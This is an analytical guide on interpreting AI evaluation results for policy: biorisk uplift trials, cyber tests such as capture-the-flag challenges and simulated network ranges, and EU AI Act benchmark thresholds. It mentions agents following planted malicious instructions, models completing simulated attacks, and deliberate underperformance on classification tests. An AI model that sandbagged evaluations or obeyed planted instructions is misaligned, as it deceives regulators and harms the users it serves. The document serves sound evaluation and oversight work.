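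These forecasts can show how much weight informed people give to a laboratory result, but they do not measure danger. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The question also covered accidental leaks, so a briefing that described 0.3% as the chance of an attack would be wrong.

### "Cannot rule out"

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" as a precaution, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

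Bengio and colleagues describe these decisions accurately and explain each one in a box. They also list the decisions among the key developments at the front, after a sentence saying that scientific advances have "heightened concerns" about biological weapons. A hurried reader could conclude that several companies had found their models dangerous, when the companies had reported that they could not establish that the models were safe. The Government Office for Science used similar wording about an existential threat in 2023.

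Whether an effect can be ruled out depends on the quality of the test as well as on the model. A vague or easy test can't exclude much, so poor testing produces more statements that an effect can't be ruled out. Such a statement also means little unless it gives the size of the effect. Hong and colleagues could say that an average effect above 2.6-fold was unlikely on tasks like theirs, but no test could rule out "meaningful help" because the term sets no threshold.

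Several companies' decisions are not independent findings, because the companies drew on some of the same public benchmarks. Ho and Berg estimate that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A company's silence is not reassuring either. When Ho and Berg looked in June 2025, they could find no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological tests.

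A company's decision to add safeguards still carries some weight as evidence, because safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, which gives the company some reason to avoid them. Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to develop a bioweapon, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. These conclusions are consistent because justifying a precaution takes less evidence than showing that the danger exists.

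### Precaution and material barriers

The case for precaution rests mainly on how large the harm could be and how slowly evidence arrives. Even a small chance of a pandemic may justify a filter on a chatbot. The evidence dilemma is severe here. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time its results appeared six months later. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies on biological tasks would be the strongest evidence but argues that benchmarks have an important place below them. SecureBio has an interest in the answer because it makes such benchmarks, but a cheap test that gives early warning can be worth having even if it often gives false alarms.

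Sceptics reply that knowledge is not the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out long procedures. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg describe the necessary laboratories as expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". The trial gives this view some support, since more than nine in ten participants failed to finish even with a laboratory provided. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urges governments to work out more precisely how AI could lead to physical harm, and not to rely on or mandate assessments that lack validity or rigour.

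But many people already have access to a laboratory, as Ho and Berg point out, and some of them have years of training. Experts disagree about whether AI would mainly help novices or make skilled people more effective, and a trial of novices can't settle that. Sceptics who cite the low completion rates should therefore limit their claims to novices.

On present evidence, precaution justifies filters, monitoring and repeated trials, but not telling a legislature that AI enables novices to make biological weapons. Some measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, make sense whichever side is right. If materials are the main barrier, screening keeps them hard to get, and if AI is reducing the need for expertise, screening matters even more.

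### The eight reporting items

The table compares the two policy uses of the virology score with the laboratory trial, whose researchers had far more room for detail.

| Item | Safety report, 2026 | House testimony, 2025 | Laboratory trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | o3 named in the body only, test unnamed and undated | Test named, "some" models | Model families and dates of access |
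| Who ran the test | A reference number | A reference number | Active Site, with funders named |
| Tasks, runs and margin | None | None | 153 people, five tasks, intervals for the main results |
| Elicitation | None for this score | None | Filters off, four hours of training, free choice among three companies' models |
| Human baseline | "Domain experts", no score | "Expert virologists", no score | Novices with only the internet |
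| Known faults | General limits of biological testing | None for this test | Low completion, simplified tasks, laboratory provided |
| Real-world claim | Effect on risk uncertain because of material barriers | Information from models could help an attacker | Modest benefit likely, not a worst-case estimate |
| Evidence cutoff | Before December 2025 | "As of today" for one other test | Data to 22 August 2025 |

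## Using cyber test results in security policy

Testing whether AI helps people do laboratory biology takes volunteers and months of work. In cybersecurity, a tester can build a simulated company network and let the model attack it, so the test is much closer to the real harm. The results also reach policymakers faster. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and eight days later two UK ministers cited AISI's tests of it in a letter to business leaders. They wrote that AI capabilities were "doubling every 4 months", but did not say which capabilities AISI had measured or how.

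### What each kind of test leaves out

In isolated challenges, also called capture-the-flag tasks, a model must get past the defences of one small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 of them, and CAISI built its own set of 285. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. A challenge leaves out most of an attack, such as choosing a target and moving from one computer to the next. Each challenge is also certain to contain a weakness, because somebody put one there.

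Vulnerability-finding tests give the model real software to search for flaws. If the organisers planted the flaws, as in DARPA's contest, the result is the percentage found. Otherwise it is only a count. Neither figure measures whether an attacker could reach and exploit a flaw in a working system. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, partly tests this by giving the model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code and measuring how powerful an attack the model can build from each.

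A model's rank can depend on the kind of test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the capture-the-flag challenges, 70.5% to 65.6%, though that difference could be due to chance. A briefing that calls one model the best at hacking should name the test behind the claim.

Ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers made sure that the attack can be completed. Nobody defends the network, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty.

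### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled in a month.

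The simple formula for a margin of error is unreliable with so few attempts, so a writer should use the Wilson interval. With *p* as the proportion of successes, *n* as the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96, it is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For 3 completions in 10 attempts, this becomes

(0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384

or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%.

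Mythos Preview's ten attempts show that it can complete the range, since a single completion would be enough. Ten attempts are far too few to estimate its success rate precisely, because a model that fails nine times out of ten and one that usually succeeds could each plausibly have produced the April result. They provide even less evidence about the improvement between versions. If the two versions were equally good and had nine completions between them, their totals would still differ by at least three about 37% of the time. Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives an interval for the change in success rate that runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60.

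Other results make it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer version completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it. The average number of steps completed is also useful because it distinguishes near successes from early failures. The April version averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the steps "are not equal units of work". The later ones need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 22 of 32 has not done 69% of the work.

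AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. This need not be prohibitively expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on a later, harder range cost $168. At that price, 50 runs would cost $8,400.

### How fast cyber time horizons double

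AISI calculates doubling times from a set of shorter, self-contained tasks rather than from its ranges, because it had only two ranges. It uses these tasks to calculate each model's time horizon at 80% success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. If the doubling time is *T* months, the time horizon grows in a year by a factor of

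2^(12/*T*)

which is 2.8 for eight months and 5.9 for 4.7. The newer figure describes the whole period since late 2024, so it is partly a new estimate of progress that had already happened when AISI published the old one. A minister who says that progress has sped up since November is claiming more than the two numbers establish.

In May the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were well ahead of both trends, represented an isolated break or a new, faster trend. AISI had good reason to be cautious. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can show that the model's time horizon is long but can barely set an upper limit on it. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

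The 4.7-month doubling time is more robust. Leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates that METR's tests of software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and used a 50% success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The three estimates are similar even though they draw on different tasks and experts, but all three groups measured the length of tasks that models can complete, not the number of successful attacks or the damage they do.

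### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Two witnesses told the House in June 2026 how many months America's rivals were behind without naming a test. CAISI calculates such a lag from benchmark results, using a method developed for school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

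CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It then compares when American models and a Chinese model reached a given level.

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading models, scoring it at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a task are about 14 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

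A single ability score works best for models that are about equally good at everything. This model scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5, but 32% on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the challenges. It weights five fields equally, so cyber accounts for only a fifth of the overall score. Someone writing about security should ask for the model's lag behind American models in cyber alone, which can be longer or shorter than the overall lag. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cyber.

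In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) assessed a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best models. Ten attempts are enough here to give some evidence of a gap, since the Wilson interval for 1 in 10 (2% to 40%) barely overlaps the one for 7 in 10 (40% to 89%).

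American models are ahead, but Kimi K3, which its developer planned to let anyone download, can now complete a simulated attack that no model had finished before April. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. American models' advantage over Kimi K3 may therefore be smaller for an ordinary criminal than it was in the tests.

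#### Rivalry and criticism

American officials have used these evaluations to argue against relying on Chinese AI. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's models lagged most in software engineering and cyber tasks. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Weaker performance doesn't show that relying on a model is dangerous, since a weaker model can still be safe to use. CAISI's security tests support Lutnick's claim better, because they found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

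Lutnick had treated the weakness of Chinese models as a reason for concern, but by November 2026 the argument had changed. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American firms were adopting them, and the chairmen treated this strength as a reason for concern. A policy that is defended with both arguments probably doesn't depend on the size of the lag, so its supporters would do better to cite the security tests.

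The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese AI widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. It suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. There are some grounds for suspicion, because CAISI's mandate includes protecting American technology from foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Its use of private tests makes contamination less likely, although outsiders can't repeat them. The disagreement probably comes more from the choice of tests than from dishonest scoring.

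Control over publication is a more serious worry. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while they implemented an executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. New assessments appeared in July. If officials can decide which evaluations the public sees, even accurate evaluations could mislead people about the trend.

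### How governments worded the results

Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Six days later Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, wrote to operators of essential services on behalf of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. She said the same evaluation had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI itself had called the model "a step up", with "continued improvement" on isolated challenges and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks, and had used neither "substantially" nor "incrementally". The first word is closer to its results on simulated attacks and the second to its results on isolated challenges, so a telecoms company that received both letters would have had to read AISI's post to find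 out why they differed.

The ministers' doubling time is less accurate. AISI's estimate in February was 4.7 months, which rounds to five. Theirs may have included Mythos, but they didn't say so. The difference matters when it compounds, since doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, not sixfold. They also applied the figure to "frontier model capabilities" in general, when AISI had measured one set of cyber tasks. They could have written:

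AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that leading AI models complete 80% of the time has doubled about every five months since late 2024. The newest models are ahead of this trend. The tasks involve small, self-contained systems.

In May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates UK financial firms, said that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". They didn't name a model, test or practitioner. AISI's published results don't establish the claim for a whole attack. Its 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones assumes that a human expert can finish, and the best model at the time failed in 4 out of 10 attempts. The claim is easier to defend for speed and cost, which the authorities also mentioned.

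The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) made a less well-supported forecast in June. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they expected AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They didn't define those expectations or cite a test, so no later result could prove them wrong. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interpreted the quoted sentence as a forecast that advanced AI hacking abilities would become broadly available within the year, which is more specific than anything in the statement.

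Loose wording did limited harm in these cases because the advice was to install updates, control access and rehearse for an attack. A company should do these things whether the doubling time is four months or eight. Restrictions on a model need better evidence because they burden people who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who wasn't a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government had not published the order, so outsiders couldn't check whether it relied on a test.

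### Overstated attacks and understated models

Sceptics can point out that, unlike on a cyber range, a real attacker usually has to get into the network first, and a security team may notice and shut the attack down. Some also point out, as Epoch AI reports, that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a fair answer to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the model's abilities, because the public version had safeguards that testers switch off.

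The opposing view is that testers get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. AISI deliberately holds scores down with a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. On the ranges, performance was still rising even at the limit of 100 million tokens. Better supporting software or a human to guide the model could raise it further.

AISI tested part of the sceptics' case with a harder range called Zero Energy and published the results on 1 December 2026. The range has stronger security controls, including automated protection on its computers, and no planted route to the goal. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A briefing needs to give the number of runs, because the Wilson interval for the success rate starts at 44% for 3 successes in 3 runs and at 72% for 10 in 10. Reports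 of the time taken also differ. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours.

The result weakens the objection that models succeed only because someone has left them a way in, but it doesn't show what would happen against a defended company. Zero Energy had no security team, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warned that the test didn't prove AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major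 Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

AISI nevertheless described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Both statements can be right, because AISI was describing what the models can do and Haigh was describing what would happen to an organisation. The same score can understate a model's ability and overstate its chance of success against a company that is watching its network. Officials deciding how urgently to improve defences should treat the score as a minimum, because underestimating an attacker is a worse mistake than overestimating one. They can't use the score to estimate how many companies will suffer a breach, which requires data on real attacks.

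### The eight reporting items

The table compares AISI's posts of April and May 2026 and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 with the ministers' letter.

| Item | AISI, April and May | CAISI on GLM-5.2, July | Ministers' letter, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Models named, but the newer Mythos Preview has no version number | Models named, with the exact form of GLM-5.2 | Mythos named, no models given for the doubling time |
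| Who ran the test | AISI | CAISI, with the developer's claims shown separately | AISI |
| Tasks, runs and margin | 10 attempts per range, no interval for the completion rate | Number of tasks and error margins | None |
| Elicitation | Token limits, but not the state of safeguards | System-level safeguards off for American models in capability tests | None |
| Human baseline | Experts' working times, many of them estimates | None for the cyber scores | "Rare expertise", with no measure |
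| Known faults | No defenders, too few long tasks | One cyber score estimated from a subset | None |
| Real-world claim | Can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside | Cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 | Businesses of every size face a growing threat |
| Evidence cutoff | None stated | None stated, and a report dated 8 July includes a figure from 17 July | None stated |

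## Writing benchmarks into law: the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, benchmark scores can help decide whether a general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk. Providers of models in this category (usually the companies that develop them) must follow extra rules that require them to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't name a benchmark or set a qualifying score. For now, the only number that puts a model in the category is the amount of computation used to train it.

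### What the text settles and what it leaves open

The category depends on the definition of high-impact capabilities in point 64 of the Act's *Article 3*. A model has such capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition compares models with each other rather than with a fixed level of danger. It doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, who records their capabilities or which tests they use. On the narrowest reading, only the best model in the world and its equals would qualify.

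The bar also rises as other models improve, so a model could drop out of the category even though it could still do everything that had worried the regulator.

Under Article 51(1), a model can qualify for the category in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which should be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The second is by a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The word "appropriate" leaves open which benchmarks to use, with what settings, and whether the provider or the regulator should run them.

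Article 51(2) sets a much more precise test, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A provider may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category despite exceeding this threshold, and a model below it may still have the capabilities. The Act doesn't explain how the provider of a smaller model would find out whether it has them.

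Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks "when necessary". The Commission therefore has a duty to act but also decides when action is necessary. The paragraph refers to thresholds in both 51(1) and 51(2), although 51(1) contains no number. It also does not specify whether a benchmark score would create its own presumption, as compute does, or only count as evidence.

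Benchmarks are one of the criteria that Annex XIII lists for the Commission's own designations. Others include the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The Act calls for an overall assessment but does not specify weights for the criteria, so it is hard to predict how the Commission would treat a mediocre model with 100 million users.

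Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties, and this one gives no minimum correlation or acceptable error rate. Researchers can check whether one test predicts scores on others, but they have no record of AI catastrophes for checking predictions of systemic risk. A test that predicts ability well can also be a poor predictor of safety, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when it compared GPQA scores with resistance to attack.

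### How a score counts at present

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply these provisions. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to a footnote, until a delegated act adds to the benchmarks or changes the thresholds, only a model's compute, and not a high benchmark score, can oblige its provider to notify the Commission. A provider that substantially modifies someone else's model has a separate compute threshold.

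A low benchmark score can help a provider keep a model out of the category. A company planning a training run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations, for example, must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, usually before training is complete. With the notification, the company may argue that the model won't be among the most advanced, and the Commission wants such arguments to include actual or forecast benchmark results. The first score the Commission sees may therefore be a forecast for a model that is still in training.

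A provider contesting its classification has a reason to choose test settings that give a low score. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and strongly advises it to supply other information, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the expected use of tools. The Commission doesn't ask for the number of test runs, a margin of error or the prompt.

The Commission doesn't let a provider escape classification by pointing to its safeguards, because it holds that the model still poses the risks the safeguards are meant to reduce. A low score should therefore carry little weight if it results from the model refusing to answer, though the guidelines don't say this explicitly.

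If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so contesting the classification doesn't delay them. If it accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially. This second notification matters because, under the guidelines, everything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts counts as part of the same model. The version on sale a year later may be much more capable than the one that was benchmarked.

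### A proposal for a benchmark threshold

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, asked a pool of 15 outside experts how to put these provisions into practice. It expects the resulting six studies to inform policy under the Act (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), sets out how a regulator could combine several benchmark scores into one number and compare it with a threshold.

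The regulator would first choose general benchmarks that are public, widely accepted and easy enough to run (roughly, under $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time). It would leave out saturated tests, meaning those on which the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. The suggested set includes GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice test with ten options per question), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and subsets of two agent benchmarks.

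GPQA Diamond would still pass the saturation rule, because even GPT-6 Astra scores more than three points below the maximum, although the test no longer separates the top models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum to allow for faulty questions. That would solve the problem if the number of faulty questions were known, but it isn't.

To combine the scores, they use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so this sum works as a rough measure of general ability. The regulator first subtracts each benchmark's average score, *m*, and divides by its spread, *s*, so that a test with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. If *x* is the model's score on a benchmark and *c* is the coefficient that the analysis gives to that benchmark, the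 combined score is the sum over all benchmarks of

*c* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models, using the first four benchmarks and leaving out the agent tests. In the simplified form of their formula, the regulator writes each score as a proportion, multiplies it by the benchmark's weight, adds up the results and subtracts 5.25. The table shows the multiplication for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

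| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH Level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's combined score is 6.23 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Each test contributes between 23% and 26% of the total once the scores are on the same scale, although GPQA Diamond seems to count for most. A plain average would give nearly the same ranking and be much easier to explain to a court. The study offers a version of that as an alternative.

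#### Choosing the reference model

The combined score has no legal effect until the regulator chooses a reference model, whose score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an arbitrary example. With that threshold, nine of the 33 models would qualify as having high-impact capabilities. If the reference were o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model in the same table, only two would. Choosing between these thresholds means deciding how many companies the law should burden, which no statistical method can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority.

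Small differences can also decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would have put it above GPT-4o. By the simple formula, sampling error on that test alone could shift the score by about 0.22 either way. This error matters because the Act is about capabilities, not scores on those exact questions.

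The study's robustness checks don't show how many models cross the legal threshold when the benchmarks change. When the researchers removed MMLU-Pro, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.91 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order). That is equivalent to reversing the order of only 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. But only a swap across the threshold has a legal effect, because it gives one company new duties and may free another from them.

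#### Errors and deliberate underperformance

The same table shows that a test can go badly wrong without any cheating. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, against the 71.5% its developer reported. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the error and call the table a proof of concept. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, scored 73.3% on MATH Level 5, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56.6%. This score looks like another error, but they don't comment on it. It may be one of the few missing scores they filled in by estimation.

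To prevent deliberate underperformance, the study proposes fixing the prompt style, temperature and number of runs, and forbidding providers from training on the test questions. The regulator could also keep a set of hidden questions. If the regulator got a substantially better result than the provider using the provider's claimed methods, the regulator's result would take precedence. This rule is sensible, but it probably wouldn't have caught the DeepSeek-R1 error, since the model would also have run out of tokens when the regulator repeated the procedure. A company's wish to look good also discourages underperformance, but only weakly if the company can publish a high score for customers under different settings.

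The study proposes testing models in stages to save money. Under its illustrative figures, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The choice of settings for the first test is especially important because a low score would end the process.

### When a new benchmark changes the result

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedures every six months. Reviews are necessary because tests saturate, but a review can change a model's legal status even if the model has not changed. The example below uses the simplified method with three equally weighted benchmarks and invented numbers.

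| Benchmark | Reference model | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 70% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 80% | 81% |
| Short coding tasks (saturated) | 99% | 99% |
| **Average before the review** | **83%** | **84%** |
| Long coding tasks (replacement) | 60% | 45% |
| **Average after the review** | **70%** | **66%** |

Before the review, Model M is one point above the reference model and has high-impact capabilities. The regulator then replaces the short coding tasks, on which all the leading models score 99%, with longer ones. Model M does poorly on these and falls four points below the threshold, so its provider no longer has the extra duties. A model that was good at long coding tasks but slightly worse at science could instead rise above the threshold, and its provider would then take on those duties.

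The new result may well be more accurate, since the old coding test no longer distinguished between the models. But the regulator had to choose the replacement, and Model M would have stayed in the category if the regulator had chosen a test on which Model M scored at least 57% and the reference model still scored 60%. An official who knows the likely scores in advance can in effect choose which companies to cover. A regulator that adopts the method should therefore fix its criteria for replacements beforehand and give providers notice of a change. It should also retest the reference model each time, because the old threshold of 83% has no meaning on the new set.

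### A second trigger based on safety tests

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another of the JRC studies, Vanschoren (2025) argues that capability scores are not enough to assess systemic risk. A model whose general ability is below the frontier can still help with a cyberattack, and a highly capable model need not be especially dangerous. He proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that also uses benchmarks for specific harms, such as help with weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of human control over a model.

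Testing would have two tiers. Every general-purpose model would go through a short capability screen and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the capability threshold, showed warning signs or were intended for high-risk uses would then face more resource-intensive tests for particular dangers. Vanschoren also wants experts to attack the models, because a fixed set of questions can miss a danger that nobody foresaw.

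His proposal fits the wording of Recital 111 better than a capability score does, since the recital calls for predictors of risk as well as ability. It fits the Act's definition of systemic risk less well, because Article 3(65) ties that risk to high-impact capabilities. A weak model with harmful tendencies would therefore be hard to classify as a systemic risk unless the Commission found its impact equivalent. The study also doesn't settle whether failing a safety benchmark would be enough by itself for that classification.

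The tests are a bigger problem, and Vanschoren acknowledges that many safety benchmarks are immature and cover only part of the risks. Some of his examples measure ability rather than a tendency to cause harm, including METR's time horizon, which he lists under loss of control. Others measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer. In AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, many models fail more than 10% of the time. But refusing every dangerous request is a safeguard, and the Commission doesn't leave a model out of the category because of its safeguards. A good result on such a test therefore shouldn't exempt a provider, though a bad one could count against it.

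Both studies carry a disclaimer that they are not Commission policy, so a briefing would be wrong to describe either as "the EU's benchmark test". Hobbhahn and colleagues also state that they don't consider whether their method is suitable for classifying models with systemic risk.

### The law in force

Providers have had duties under this part of the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, says the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

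Access to the models may matter more for benchmarks than the fines do, because the Commission no longer has to rely on the scores providers report. But it may not have enough staff to run the tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain on the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

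#### The Code of Practice

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider has to evaluate it, whatever its benchmark scores were. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with this and other duties, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who submit a framework for managing risk and a report on each model.

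The Code's third draft, which Vanschoren quotes, called for evaluations that measure accurately within the test, carry over to the real world and give consistent results when repeated. It listed benchmarks alongside red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations, so a provider couldn't rely on a multiple-choice score alone. The wording may have changed in the final Code, so it's worth checking these requirements there before citing them as current duties.

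#### Designations and the threshold

The Commission is not known to have officially announced that it has designated a model under Annex XIII. One unofficial website claims that it has, but a policy document shouldn't repeat this without a published decision. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model's presence on that list wouldn't prove that it was designated under Annex XIII, since models can also be listed because of their training compute.

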